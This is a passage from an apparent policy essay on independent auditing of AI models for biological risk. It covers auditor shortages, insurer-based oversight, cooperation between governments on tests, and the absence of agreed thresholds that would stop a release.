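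The shortage of experts is the hardest objection to answer. The Belfer Center recognises that companies and their overseers need the same few people. It recommends high pay for auditors and limits on joining a company they have audited. Those limits would reduce conflicts of interest, but they could also put off good candidates by ruling out some of the best-paid jobs in their field. A government agency would face the same shortage while offering lower salaries.

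The Belfer Center also considers using insurers, which would charge less to companies with better safeguards. Insurers specialize in pricing risk, so they depend less on former AI staff. But they would have to price the risk of a disaster that has never happened, using the same uncertain tests as everyone else. I don't see how they could do that well yet.

Training more testers would take years. In the meantime, governments could share results and divide the work. For example, one government could maintain secret test questions while another paid for laboratory trials. The September 2026 dispute over British access to American models shows how easily this cooperation can break down.

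#### After a bad result

SecureBio points out that nothing requires American developers to act on an outside tester's findings. Panjabi describes handling a similar problem in the White House in 2023, when bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. His team had already agreed to act if there was sustained spread between people. They checked data from nearby emergency rooms, found no unusual rise in cases and decided not to alert the president.

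An audit also needs agreement in advance on which results would stop a release. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require companies to publish their own thresholds, but neither law specifies such a result for biology. The European Commission can take a model off the market, but it has not published one either.
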